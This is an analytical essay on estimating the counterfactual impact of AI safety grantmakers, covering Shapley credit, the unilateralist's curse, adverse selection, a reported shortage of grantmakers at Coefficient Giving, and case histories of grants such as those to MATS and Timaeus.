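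In the table, A's Shapley value is 50 in both cases, but A's withdrawal would lose nothing in one and 100 in the other. A funder deciding whether to withdraw needs to know which case it is in. Suppose either funder could pay alone, and A also knows of a project worth 30 that nobody else would support. A's credit for staying is 50, which is more than 30. But if A stayed for that reason, it would make the same mistake as the fifth rescuer at the mine, because the two funders would produce 100 in total, compared with 130 if A funded the other project.

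A calculation that includes the second project avoids this mistake, giving A a Shapley value of 65 for leaving and 50 for staying. But with two funders, each one's Shapley value is half of what it could do alone, plus half of the difference between their joint total and what the other could do alone. A's decision changes only the joint total, so its Shapley value is higher for leaving only because the joint total is 130 if A leaves and 100 if it stays. A could have compared those totals directly.

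*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" where people cooperate. That seems too strong, but the value is useful when the same funders deal with each other year after year. If one funder always completes the projects another has started, the other has a reason to commit early to its favourites and leave others to pay the rest. Agreeing on shares beforehand can prevent this, much as GiveWell's compromise did. Once the other funder's behaviour is settled, a funder's share of past credit no longer matters to its choice.

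The Shapley value also depends on which parties the calculation includes. In an invented example from Sempere, a charity's reminders get an extra 500,000 people vaccinated. The charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one party, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary. A grantmaker's share would likewise shrink if the calculation included the approver, the founder and the founder's first employees. In another of Sempere's examples, three equally good applicants compete for one employer's job, which is worth 100. The employer's Shapley value is 75 and each applicant's is 8.33, including the two who aren't hired. These values may be a reasonable way to share credit, but the applicants couldn't use them to decide whether to accept the job.

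### When the other funder would have paid later

Another funder's willingness to pay is often only a willingness to pay eventually. In that case the grant frees the other funder's money and also brings the project forward. If t is the value of the time gained, the formula becomes:

**effect = p(m + t) + (1 − p)v**

With v = 100, p = 0.7, m = 5 and t = 20, the effect is 47.5. It falls to 33.5 if the other funder would have paid just as soon.

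The size of t depends on why the project is useful. Suppose a research group would produce 20 units of value a year for five years, after which advances in AI would make its work obsolete. Starting a year late loses a year's output, so t is 20. A good textbook might be nearly as useful if it came out a year later, in which case t is close to zero. Advice on a bill that legislators will vote on next month may be worthless after the vote. Another funder's approval in six months is then no substitute, so p should be zero even if that funder likes the project.

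Applicants with job offers may not wait even that long. 80,000 Hours notes that an answer a week sooner could change whether they choose the job or the project, so a short delay may prevent the project entirely.

The giver's dilemma can also harm a project that eventually gets funded, by delaying it. Two funders might each wait six months for the other to pay before one of them does. Someone who checked only whether the project was funded would miss this harm. A grantmaker who persuades one of them to pay at the start gets the project its money six months earlier, even though both were willing to fund it all along.

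### Why a yes and a no have different effects

When any one of several funders can pay for a project, it goes ahead unless all of them refuse. This is a serious problem if the project would do harm, for instance by publishing research that helps people misuse AI.

Suppose five funders consider such a project independently, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that all five refuse is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one approves is 41%. If one of the five is certain to refuse, the chance of at least one approval falls only to 34%.

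Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. If N parties each have a chance e of wrongly approving a project, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − (1 − e)^N. In their model, nobody is selfish or biased. Each party estimates the project's value with some random error, and the project goes ahead if the highest estimate is positive. If the project's harm equals one standard deviation of those errors, the chance of a mistaken approval is 16% with one party and about 50% with four.

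Good projects benefit from having many possible funders. If each of five funders has a 50% chance of approving a good project, the chance that at least one approves it is 97%, or 94% if one of them refuses. So a grantmaker who approves the good project instead of refusing it raises its chance of going ahead by 6 percentage points. If she approves the harmful project, she raises its chance by 66 points. Her approval changes the outcome most when the other funders are unlikely to approve the project, which is also when she has most reason to doubt her judgement.

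These figures assume that the funders make their mistakes independently. In a small field they read the same papers and consult the same experts, so their mistakes will overlap. If they all made the same mistakes, the chance that someone approves the harmful project would be 10% however many funders there were. The true figure is probably between 10% and 41%.

When a project needs every funder, one refusal is enough to stop it, just as one approval was enough to fund it in the earlier case. If five funders must all contribute and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, a good project fails 41% of the time. If one of the five is certain to contribute, the failure rate falls only to 34%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse and compare it to a veto in the UN Security Council.

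They propose several remedies. Funders can share their evidence before deciding. A funder who can't do this can assume that everyone else judged the project worse than she did, estimate its value on that basis, and raise her standard accordingly. In one version of the model, where projects have an average value of zero and errors are as large as the real differences between projects, each of four funders should approve only if her estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. The funders can also take a majority vote, or each can imagine how the vote would go and act on that.

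In the example with five funders, a majority vote would cut the chance of funding the harmful project from 41% to under 1%, but it would also cut the chance of funding the good project from 97% to 50%. Under such a rule, a grantmaker who sees the value of a project that her colleagues have missed can't fund it on her own.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed the US government's poor prospects in Vietnam, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues argue that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, and that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have been a useful counterweight.

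It seems sensible for grantmakers to defer more to other funders when a project's worst plausible outcome is more serious. One enthusiastic funder can reasonably back a project alone if failure would only waste money, but if it could do lasting damage, she should first find out why the others said no.

### Proposals that other funders turned down

Adverse selection is a related problem that affects even harmless projects. Linch (2023) warns in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* that when nobody else is funding a fairly well-known project, there is sometimes a reason. Linch wrote as a volunteer and occasional contractor for the Long-Term Future Fund, which receives many such proposals.

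A new grantmaker usually can't tell why a proposal has no money. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* lists four possibilities. Other grantmakers may never have looked at it, or they may have rejected it for bad reasons, for good reasons, or for reasons that don't matter to the new funder. The paper also cautions against always assuming that others had good reasons to reject a proposal, since funding in this field is far from efficient.

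The reason can greatly change the estimate. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and every funder independently judges 80% of them correctly.

| What the grantmaker knows about a proposal she likes | Chance that it is good |
|---|---|
| No other funder has assessed it | 80% |
| It has no money, and there is an even chance that one other funder assessed it | 73% |
| One other funder assessed and rejected it | 50% |
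| Two other funders assessed and rejected it | 20% |

In the third row, her approval and the other funder's rejection cancel out because the two are equally good judges. If the other funder had rejected the project because it had run out of money, the chance would stay at 80%.

A rejected proposal can still be the better choice. Suppose good projects are worth 100 and bad ones are worth nothing. A proposal that the only other funder has rejected on its merits has an expected value of 50, and because the project won't happen without her, the effect of her grant is also 50. A proposal that nobody has assessed has an expected value of 80, but if another funder has a 70% chance of paying for it and m is 5, the effect of her grant is only 27.5. If bad projects do harm and are worth −100, the rejected proposal has an expected value of zero, and she would need some evidence that the other funder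 lacked before paying for it.

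## Hiring records and grantmakers' own accounts

Since late 2025, several AI safety grantmakers have said publicly that the field has too few grantmakers and that a job often stays empty when one candidate turns it down. If they are right, q in the hiring formula is high, and someone who takes such a job adds far more than Sophie did at her charity.

Jake Mendel, who works on technical AI safety at Coefficient Giving, said in November 2025 that when the organisation offered him the job about a year earlier, it told him it had no other candidates left. His team now wanted three or four more people, but he doubted it would find them, because it was looking for people who could succeed as researchers and most of them want to stay in research.

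Mendel also argued that grantmakers affect more than borderline proposals, even if any colleague would approve the excellent ones. He spends most of his time getting better proposals written, by publishing calls for particular research, suggesting topics to promising researchers and pushing applicants towards bigger plans. His team had tripled in size within a year and roughly tripled its grants, and he thought the value per dollar had stayed about the same. That value should have dropped if the new staff had only funded weaker applications from the same pool.

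Few insiders report a result this measurable, but it is hard to attribute to the extra staff alone. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the team gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. Alexander Berger, who wrote the letter, credits a detailed call for proposals, and the team also changed its approval process to move faster. An organisation that has decided to give more will usually hire more too, so grants and headcount can rise together even if the grants depend little on headcount. The team itself also judged that quality had held up, and it was judging grants less than a year old.

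Julian Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving after two and a half years, estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time, or 70 to 90 including programme leaders, advisers and similar staff. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and has little confidence in it. His account of what he saw at work is more reliable. He says the organisation rejected or delayed proposals that might well have met the bar because nobody had time to assess them, and his team never explored many promising ideas for new projects. He also thinks that extra grantmakers bring in extra money, since donors give more readily when someone can find and check projects for them.

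Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2026), made the strongest claim in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He expected a new hire to move over $30 million in the first year and said the figure might plausibly exceed $100 million. If Coefficient Giving hired one person fewer, he wrote, that money would usually stay in an account for another year. He also said that when a strong candidate declined, the organisation often hired one fewer grantmaker rather than a slightly worse one, and that it routinely ended hiring rounds with fewer hires than planned. The job advertisement, Coefficient Giving's *[CLOSED] GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, gives a lower average of over $10 million a year per grantmaker across AI and biosecurity, but adds that many move more than $50 million in their first year.

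All three men gathered this evidence at Coefficient Giving, and Mendel and Muehlhauser were recruiting for their own teams. Hazell was about to join the Astralis Foundation, another funder that benefits if more people want to become grantmakers. Coefficient Giving also funds 80,000 Hours, which repeats the $30 million figure. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, Zurek (2026) warns that the material on grantmakers comes largely from Coefficient Giving's own staff. These sources agree with each other, but their evidence comes mostly from one employer.

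The account may still be true. Only insiders know which proposals nobody had time to read, and Hazell volunteers that Coefficient Giving has probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly. The organisation has also acted as if staff time were scarce. In January 2026 it closed its open call for AI governance proposals to give staff more time to find and fill gaps themselves, according to its *Request for Proposals*. Muehlhauser says he would have preferred to have enough staff to do both.

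### How long the money waits

Good Ventures, a foundation with billions of dollars, has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an account of a conversation with Cari Tuna. A staff shortage at Coefficient Giving therefore delays the foundation's grants.

Taken literally, Muehlhauser's claim is that a missing grantmaker delays $30 million in grants by a year, not that the field loses the money. G in the hiring formula is then only the value of having the grants a year sooner, which could be much less than the value of the grants themselves.

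If the shortage lasts longer, so does the delay. Suppose a funder budgets $100 million this year and $200 million next year, but its staff can place only $70 million and $140 million. It will have $30 million left over after the first year and $90 million after the second. One more grantmaker who placed $30 million in the first year and then left would have cut the second figure to $60 million. Without her, an extra $30 million stays unspent until the staff can place more each year than the funder budgets.

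Emily Oehlsen, who leads the AI and biosecurity work at Coefficient Giving, argues that money today is worth more to organisations than money in two years, because they need time to hire, expand and plan. This matters most to people who share her view that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, since someone who expects it in 2050 loses much less by waiting.

Money that AI grantmakers can't place may go to other causes rather than sit unspent. Good Ventures also funds work outside AI, and in 2026 it and Coefficient Giving raised their allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. There is no sign that the increase came out of the AI budget, but it shows that Good Ventures has other uses for the money.

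### If the money is there, why are good organisations short of it?

The blogger Scott Alexander, commenting on Muehlhauser's post, said he could immediately name five organisations that could each put an extra $10 million to good use. His examples, which he said he hadn't thought through, were Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. Placing that money does not seem to need rare skill. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders, who have sometimes included Alexander, spend a month or two directing millions of dollars to groups like these because the groups seem good and short of funds. He argued that either this works, and Coefficient Giving could do it too, or it works so badly that the fund should stop doing it.

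Another commenter, Julia Wise, pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year, though perhaps not as generously as Alexander had in mind. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why one that his colleagues rate highly might still be short of money:

- It wants a wider range of funders, and money from elsewhere is scarcer.
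- It could use more money well, but not well enough to meet the bar.
- It has only recently become able to spend more, and Coefficient Giving can't reinvestigate every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting in the queue for a renewal or a bigger grant, and nobody has time to look at it soon.

Only the last two reasons involve a shortage of grantmakers. Another hire at Coefficient Giving won't help a group that wants other funders, and if a group's extra spending would fall below the bar, Coefficient Giving prefers to keep the money. Muehlhauser explained how idle money and underfunded organisations can exist together, but he didn't say how common each reason was, so his reply doesn't show how much of the gap new staff would close.

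He said that Coefficient Giving was happy to fund many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees generously, but that in some cases he knew something unfavourable that the fund's recommenders might have missed. Larks, another commenter, concluded that Coefficient Giving should tell the fund which grantees fell into each group. That would keep the fund from backing groups with hidden problems and let it take over some of Coefficient Giving's queue, which would make each of Coefficient Giving's own grantmakers less necessary.

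Muehlhauser's better answer was that he expected the new staff to spend perhaps a majority of their time on strategy and active grantmaking. Active grantmaking takes much longer per grant than responding to applications, which is what the Survival and Flourishing Fund does. With this answer he largely conceded Alexander's point about existing organisations. The case for another grantmaker then depends on whether she can create projects that would otherwise not exist, rather than on her placing $10 million with METR.

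### Twenty-eight workers for every grantmaker

Marcus Abramovitch doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. He extrapolated earlier estimates of the AI safety workforce to about 1,400 full-time workers, assumed 50 grantmakers based on Hazell's post, and got 28 workers per grantmaker. If an average organisation has ten people, each grantmaker would handle about three organisations, and he would expect a typical grantmaker to handle many more. He thought the real load should be even lighter, because many of the 1,400 work for AI companies or governments and don't need grants, and because renewals for established groups need less review.

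A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who posts as cb, speaking personally, replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio wasn't very informative anyway. In cb's view, the better comparison was with the number of people who could be working in AI safety if somebody funded them, because much of a grantmaker's work is bringing such people in. Renewals can also take time, cb added, because grantmakers advise on strategy, suggest new areas and help with important hires. One of cb's colleagues had worked closely with Heron AI Security on a list of urgent problems in information security, which Heron's new programmes now address.

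Abramovitch was not convinced. He said the ratio of grantmakers to workers must matter at some point, because if there were one grantmaker for every worker, everyone would agree that some grantmakers should do the work themselves. He also thought a large amount of unspent money might be a reason for grantmakers to move into direct work rather than a reason to hire more of them.

Grants per person are a better measure of how busy grantmakers are. Coefficient Giving's technical team made more than 200 grants in 2025, and Mendel counted only three grant investigators on it that November, which works out to about 70 grants each, or more than one a week. Colleagues on other teams may have helped, and many of the grants came from a single call for proposals, but the three investigators were still busy. It is harder to say whether a fourth would have added much, because the average grant was worth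 less than $800,000 and a busy team can spend a lot of its time on small grants that matter little.

David T, a commenter, thought AI safety had rather few grantmakers for its size compared with fields such as space technology, where applications can run to 75 pages and need a specialist to evaluate them. He asked how much AI safety funders use part-time outside reviewers, the standard way to relieve such a shortage, but conceded that truly independent AI experts might be hard to find.

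### Giving more with less checking

A commenter called Buhl suggested that Coefficient Giving investigate grants less instead of hiring more people, because its grantmakers seemed to spend a lot of time forming their own detailed opinions about each one. In the same thread, Ebenezer Dukakis gave a reason for caution, writing that the organisation's past grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight. But he thought it should respond with a public account of what went wrong rather than with more staff.

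At the end of June, Hazell replied to Buhl that, as far as he could tell, AI safety grantmakers were already investigating less rigorously than a year earlier. Coefficient Giving has since confirmed this for its own work. According to Oehlsen's update, it has shortened its investigations so that each grantmaker can complete more. It has also moved to larger grants, and most of the grants over $20 million that it has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

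The effect on spending was large. In March Berger had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because some teams would spend their time building new organisations. In its May job advertisement, Coefficient Giving forecast about $1 billion for AI and biosecurity together. By September AI alone was on course to pass $1 billion, and biosecurity grants had already exceeded $150 million. Anyone hired through that advertisement can have contributed little to this, since applications did not close until 24 May.

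When Coefficient Giving decided to give faster, it did so largely without the new hires, by changing its procedures and making bigger grants. This counts against the claim that a missing grantmaker usually leaves $30 million idle. But large renewals take little staff time per dollar, and Oehlsen says staff time is still the main limit on the organisation's impact. She also expects to keep refusing good proposals to concentrate on the most important ones. One more grantmaker will therefore probably have less effect on the annual total than Muehlhauser's figure suggests, and more effect on slow work such as finding founders, which large renewals can easily crowd out.

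### Too few applications, then 1,500

In its spring 2026 round, Coefficient Giving hoped to hire more than ten people across five teams working on AI and biosecurity. Most would be grantmakers, but it also wanted two chiefs of staff and a senior generalist. It wrote in the advertisement that its biggest constraint was "people, not funding" and strongly encouraged anyone unsure of their qualifications to apply. It later extended the 17 May deadline by a week because, Muehlhauser said, it had not received enough applications.

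In June a commenter using the name Schizoid Rentoid posted what they said was the rejection letter for these jobs. In it, Coefficient Giving said it had received over 1,500 applications and could advance only a fraction. The commenter concluded that the shortage was imaginary. In May an anonymous critic had suggested, without offering evidence, that the organisation extended the deadline to look more selective by collecting more applicants.

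Both statements can easily be true. Many people apply at the last minute, so the total in mid-May may have been far below 1,500. The letter's total also covers every role in the round, and the roles were very different. The China specialist had to speak fluent Mandarin and know Chinese politics or business well, and the US policy team strongly preferred people based in Washington. Hundreds of applications for the generalist jobs wouldn't help fill either position.

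The main explanation is probably the funder's hiring standard. Suppose 1,500 people apply for ten jobs, the funder recognises half of those who would do the job well, and a third of the people it wants turn it down. If 4% of applicants would do the job well, there are 60 of them. The funder recognises 30, and 20 are willing to take the ten jobs, so it can easily replace anyone who declines. If only 1% would do it well, about five are recognised and willing, and each further refusal leaves another job unfilled. So the same number of applications could mean that q is close to zero or close to one, depending on a percentage that outsiders don't know.

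The extended deadline is only weak evidence of a high q. It suggests that Coefficient Giving wanted more choice in mid-May, but an employer with several adequate candidates and no outstanding one might also extend a deadline. The direct evidence on unfilled posts is Muehlhauser's statement that rounds routinely end with fewer hires than planned, along with Mendel's account of his own job offer. A table of planned posts, offers, refusals and hires for the past five rounds would be far more useful than either. An arrangement Mendel proposed to applicants could also have tested whether posts go unfilled. Applicants who wanted the job only if the team was short of people could say so, and he would tell them if enough good candidates applied.

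Oehlsen wrote in September that the organisation was hiring aggressively, but did not say how many people it had hired from the May round. By July it was recruiting a founding team for US AI policy, whose grantmakers would each direct tens of millions of dollars a year, according to Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*. In August it was looking for recruiters, including headhunters. These later openings could mean that the May round fell short or that the organisation's plans had grown. Berger had said in March that it aimed to add about 70 staff across all causes during the year.

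### A shortage of everyone

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes many applicants and few hires in much of the field as well. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and some still leave places unfilled. General operations jobs attract hundreds of people, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Coefficient Giving's account of its own hiring is more believable because employers with different incentives report the same problem.

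The shortage of grantmakers appears to be one of several in AI safety. Zurek finds signs that the field also lacks senior researchers, people to manage researchers, information security experts, experienced political operators and heads of operations. The survey evidence for this is limited. Respondents to a 2023 survey often mentioned security experts as particularly needed. Those surveyed at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum ranked leadership and strategy as the most valuable skills to recruit for, but they were asked about effective altruism as a whole, not just AI safety. Such surveys record what respondents say they want and don't measure how many jobs stay open.

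If good people are scarce everywhere, a grantmaker is hard to replace, but she would also have been hard to replace as a researcher, so o rises along with q in the hiring formula. One grantmaker told Zurek that this is partly why funders hire so many young people, since moving a senior person out of other AI safety work often loses more than it gains.

Hiring a grantmaker can take a leader away from another AI safety organisation or bring new experience into the field, and recent hires include both. Coefficient Giving's staff profiles *Ben Goldhaber*, *Erin Robertson*, *Ed Williams* and *Samantha Wright* cover four people who joined between April and June 2026. Robertson left Arcadia Impact, an AI safety charity she had founded and co-directed, which grew from two employees to more than 20 in her time there. Goldhaber had incubated new organisations at the Future of Life Foundation. Williams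 had worked on data centre policy in the British civil service, and Wright had funded climate communications at another foundation. Four profiles are too few to tell which kind of hire is more common.

Some of the shortage also depends on pay. The advertised salaries ran from $151,800 for the most junior grantmakers to $319,500 for the most senior, depending on team and location. Berger says that some candidates could earn millions a year doing safety work at AI companies, which they consider about as valuable. He doesn't intend to match that but was considering making pay more competitive. A funder that believes one hire moves $30 million a year could double a $200,000 salary for less than 1% of that sum. The higher salary might attract people who care mostly about money, and the funder would have to raise its existing staff's pay too. Still, a severe shortage reported at current salaries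 doesn't show that suitable people don't exist.

### Why not hire the runner-up?

Robi Rahman put this question to Muehlhauser on the day his post appeared. Muehlhauser replied that the organisation sometimes does, but that it hires only people who meet a high standard of fit for the role, and too few applicants do, as far as it can tell at the time. One reason for the standard is that managers' time is also scarce. Several readers found this inadequate. An anonymous commenter said that busy managers could hardly justify leaving millions unspent and wondered whether some people simply wanted elite colleagues. Rahman suggested hiring more managers.

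The critics have a point if the $30 million figure is right. Suppose a manager directs $50 million a year, and supervising a mediocre recruit would take a fifth of her time. The organisation would lose $10 million of her grants and might gain $20 million of his, so it should hire him if only the amount of money moved matters. Refusing could still be right if his grants would be much worse than hers or would do harm. Hazell adds that a manager can check a researcher's paper before publication, whereas a poor judgement about a grant is harder to catch quickly and has more serious consequences. Mendel's team expected to lower its hiring standard slightly in late 2025. Mendel feared vague long-term damage from lowering it a lot, but acknowledged that the team might have the balance wrong.

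For a candidate with an offer, the reason hardly matters. If the organisation's standard is too high, the seat will still stay empty if she declines, so q is as high as it would be in a true shortage. The reason matters more to anyone trying to fix the problem, because lowering a mistaken standard is easier than persuading researchers to change careers. It also affects how long q will stay high.

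Seniority makes a difference too. Alexander had understood from an earlier exchange with Hazell that grantmakers needed six or more years of experience, but Hazell and Muehlhauser both rejected this. Muehlhauser named four people, including Hazell, whom his team hired straight from university or during or soon after graduate school, and said that all of them had moved "tons of money" within 18 months. Jenna Parr later pointed out that all four had attended Harvard or Oxford. Muehlhauser also said that the organisation can take on only so many beginners before it needs more managers. If managers are the limit, a beginner who accepts an offer may take another good beginner's place, so q is lower for her. An experienced person who can supervise three beginners may add more than one position.

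Peter Slattery proposed that funders test people before employing them by letting many of them make very small grants or work part-time, then giving the best larger budgets. A funder that did this would depend less on interviews. It would also have partly trained substitutes when a grantmaker left, so the scheme would make each grantmaker easier to replace as well as easing the shortage.

### Scher's four combinations

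Aaron Scher, commenting on Muehlhauser's post in July, asked when it would not be a good time to hire grantmakers. Nearly everyone thinks their team needs more people, so he wanted to know what would distinguish a real shortage from the usual wish to grow. He outlined four situations.

| | Little money | Plenty of money |
|---|---|---|
| **Many strong applicants** | A: Grantmakers are important for choosing among them, but the field may not need many | B: Existing staff can set a fairly low bar and fund most applicants, though more staff would help to avoid harmful grants |
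| **Few strong applicants** | C: Grantmakers should do direct work themselves, or raise money | D: Unclear. Perhaps funders should stop hiring and staff should switch to direct work |

Scher thought D came closest to the present. Coefficient Giving had more money than it could spend on projects it expected to succeed, and had responded with active grantmaking. The value of more grantmakers therefore depended mainly on whether active grantmaking works. He expected it to be very difficult, because most field-building is, and he hadn't seen evidence to justify confidence in it. Without such evidence, a funder might do better to spend more on ordinary training and recruitment programmes.

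The insiders' statements don't all fit one box. Hazell says plausible proposals go unread, which suggests B. Muehlhauser says critical gaps remain for which the organisation hasn't had good applications, and Oehlsen says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Both statements suggest D. The field is probably in B for some kinds of work and in D for others. In B, a new grantmaker mostly gets money to existing applicants sooner. In D, she has almost nothing to do unless she can find founders, and a shortage of founders may limit her as much as a shortage of grantmakers limits the funder. Muehlhauser's answer is that grantmakers can find more founders by searching longer and outside their usual circles.

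Jay K, replying to Scher, thought that lowering the bar in B was harder than it sounds, because donors attach conditions to their money and the legal and administrative work grows roughly with the number of grants, however small they are. He agreed that the position on active grantmaking was confused. He listed several projects he considered successes, but suspected that experience in the for-profit world might count against the method.

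Berger writes in his letter that helping to create a new organisation initially takes far more work per dollar than funding an old one, but can pay off more because the new organisation can absorb much larger grants. He says many of Coefficient Giving's best grants were far above the funding bar once they existed, but existed only because its staff had recruited a founder or in effect incubated the organisation. If so, comparing how two grantmakers would judge the same applications would miss their largest contributions, which never appear as close decisions. Berger also warns against funders who think they have all the answers and treat grantees almost as subcontractors. Buhl's experience of helping to start organisations also suggests caution, because it is hard to pass on a vision to somebody else and hard to find a talented founder who isn't already doing something as good. A person with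 a clear idea may therefore achieve more by carrying it out than by persuading two others to try.

None of this gives the success rate Scher asked for, which would have to include searches that found no founder and new organisations that closed. Hazell concedes that many of the successes that impress him most are too sensitive to describe, so outsiders have to rely on grants whose history is public. He advises anyone whose career decision depends on the undisclosed successes to ask grantmakers privately.

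## Histories of particular grants

Outsiders don't have the success rate that Scher asked for, so they have to judge grantmakers from a handful of grants that funders and grantees have described. One of the best-known accounts concerns MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors.

### The first grant to MATS

Berger writes in his letter for Coefficient Giving that the organisation made its first grant to the future MATS, of $250,000, in 2019, when it was a side project of students connected to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, 446 fellows have taken part over four years. About 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. In May 2025 Coefficient Giving recommended another $23.6 million over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research*.

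The early history of MATS is less clear than the story suggests. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recorded three grants totalling $195,000 for MATS, which it described as a two-month programme. The grants went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity working with the Stanford group. When Open Philanthropy later gave about $1 million for the second cohort, it dated its previous support to November 2021. The four years in MATS's own count also fit a 2021 start better than a 2019 one.

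Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* does list a $250,000 grant to the same charity in January 2019, but the money was for machine-learning engineers to work with a research centre at Berkeley. Berger may have mixed up the two grants, or he may be counting an earlier student programme that grew into MATS. He gave the 2019 date again in the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

AI safety had few funders in 2019, which limited who else might have paid for the programme. By the second cohort, another fund was supporting MATS alongside Open Philanthropy. The first grant probably mattered most, since the students had no results yet to show other funders. But without it, they might have run a smaller version or found the money a few months later.

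The 80% figure is also a weaker measure of the programme's effect than it seems. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, says it puts more emphasis on speeding up researchers than on converting people to the field, and some fellows had done AI safety research before they arrived. If 80% of the 446 fellows, or about 357, work in AI safety, and two-thirds of them would have done so anyway, then MATS would have added about 119 people to the field and helped the other 238 become better researchers or enter the field sooner.

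The testimony about Apollo Research, an AI testing group, is stronger. Marius Hobbhahn, one of its founders, says in MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He gives the believable reason that founders need to know and trust each other, and MATS let them see each other's work without committing to anything. However, he was writing for the programme's own website, and he attended in the winter of 2022–23, after at least two funders had backed MATS.

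Even if Apollo needed MATS and MATS needed the first grant, a different grantmaker at Open Philanthropy might have made that grant. Berger credits the organisation without singling out a grantmaker. He makes a similar claim about Redwood Research in an interview, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), saying that such infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He is probably right, but that could be true even if every grantmaker who worked on Redwood was easy to replace.

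### Timaeus and the value of being early

Manifund, a charity that runs a funding website, gives experts called regrantors budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 to spend on projects they choose. In late 2023 four of them gave a total of $143,200 to Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues. The team wanted to find out whether developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside AI models during training, was worth pursuing. They later founded the research organisation Timaeus, which received $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

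In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have got its later funding anyway. He credits Manifund with getting Timaeus started several months sooner and making it more financially secure. Richardson works for Manifund and was raising money for the regranting programme, so he had an incentive to claim more, which makes his concession more credible than the usual success story.

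Hoogland gives Manifund more credit. He says this was his team's first research funding, that other funders could see who had backed it and why, and that he is "pretty sure" this contributed significantly to the team's later grants. But a grantee who may need money again has a reason to be generous to an early supporter, and Hoogland can't know how the later funders would have decided without Manifund. If the early money raised the chance of the $500,000 grant from 75% to 90%, Manifund could claim 15% of what that grant achieved, or $75,000 worth, in addition to the time saved, minus whatever the Survival and Flourishing Fund would otherwise have done with that share of the money.

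One regrantor, Evan Hubinger, had an advantage over most funders because he had mentored Hoogland at MATS and knew things about him that a written proposal wouldn't show. But the four regrantors gave an average of only $35,800 each, and two other respected researchers had endorsed the project. If Hubinger had declined, the other three might have given more, or the team might have started with less. His counterfactual impact was therefore probably much smaller than Manifund's, unless his support persuaded the others.

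MATS also lists Timaeus among the organisations its alumni founded. Coefficient Giving can claim some credit for Timaeus because it funded MATS, MATS because it trained Hoogland, and Hubinger because he recognised Hoogland's ability. The two later funders can claim some credit too. Each claim may be fair, but adding them up would count Timaeus five times.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, was running on $35,000 a year with two part-time staff when two Manifund regrantors gave it $37,000. One of them, Joel Becker, said philanthropists were scared of China as a topic, partly because they lacked expertise and partly for political reasons. If so, other funders had stayed away for reasons unrelated to ChinaTalk's quality, which makes adverse selection less of a worry and the grant more likely to have mattered. ChinaTalk has since grown from 26,000 subscribers to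 51,000, although Chinese AI also became much bigger news over the same period.

The other grant went to Gavin Leech, who asked for $8,000 to $17,000 to update a survey of AI safety research. Two regrantors gave $9,000, enough for the basic version. Open Philanthropy added $5,000 after one of its staff learned of the proposal from a Manifund post. Leech received at least $21,000, more than his highest request, and put the excess towards the next year's edition. The last donors therefore changed little about the survey they thought they were funding. Neel Nanda, one of the two regrantors, is less convinced than Richardson that the grant was particularly good.

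### Two researchers with other offers

Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving told 80,000 Hours about a seed grant to two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab to start an organisation. She thinks the grant probably wouldn't have happened if her team had been slower or had fewer grantmakers, because the researchers "both had other offers".

Those offers are better evidence that speed mattered than a general statement would be, because the researchers had a real alternative and probably a deadline. But the offers also mean the grant achieved less, because the two would have had other work without it. If they turned down jobs at another AI safety organisation, the field gained only the difference between their work at the new organisation and what they would have added in those jobs beyond the people hired instead. If the offers came from companies with no interest in safety, the gain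 was much larger. Brewer did not name the researchers or say who wanted to hire them, so outsiders can't tell which was the case.

Brewer also attributes the grant to her team's speed and size, not to her own judgement. Another grantmaker with a free week might have done just as well. Her account is therefore better evidence for hiring more grantmakers than for the idea that she was hard to replace.

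Hazell had a more personal role in the fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, because he suggested the project as well as recommending the grant. But the institute had already considered the idea, and he proposed it because earlier fellowships had a good record, which every other grantmaker in the field could also have seen. The effect of his advice also can't be separated from the effect of the grant, since the institute received them together. A smaller intervention, such as a phone call followed by an ordinary application to another funder, might have been enough.

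### Cotra's benchmarks

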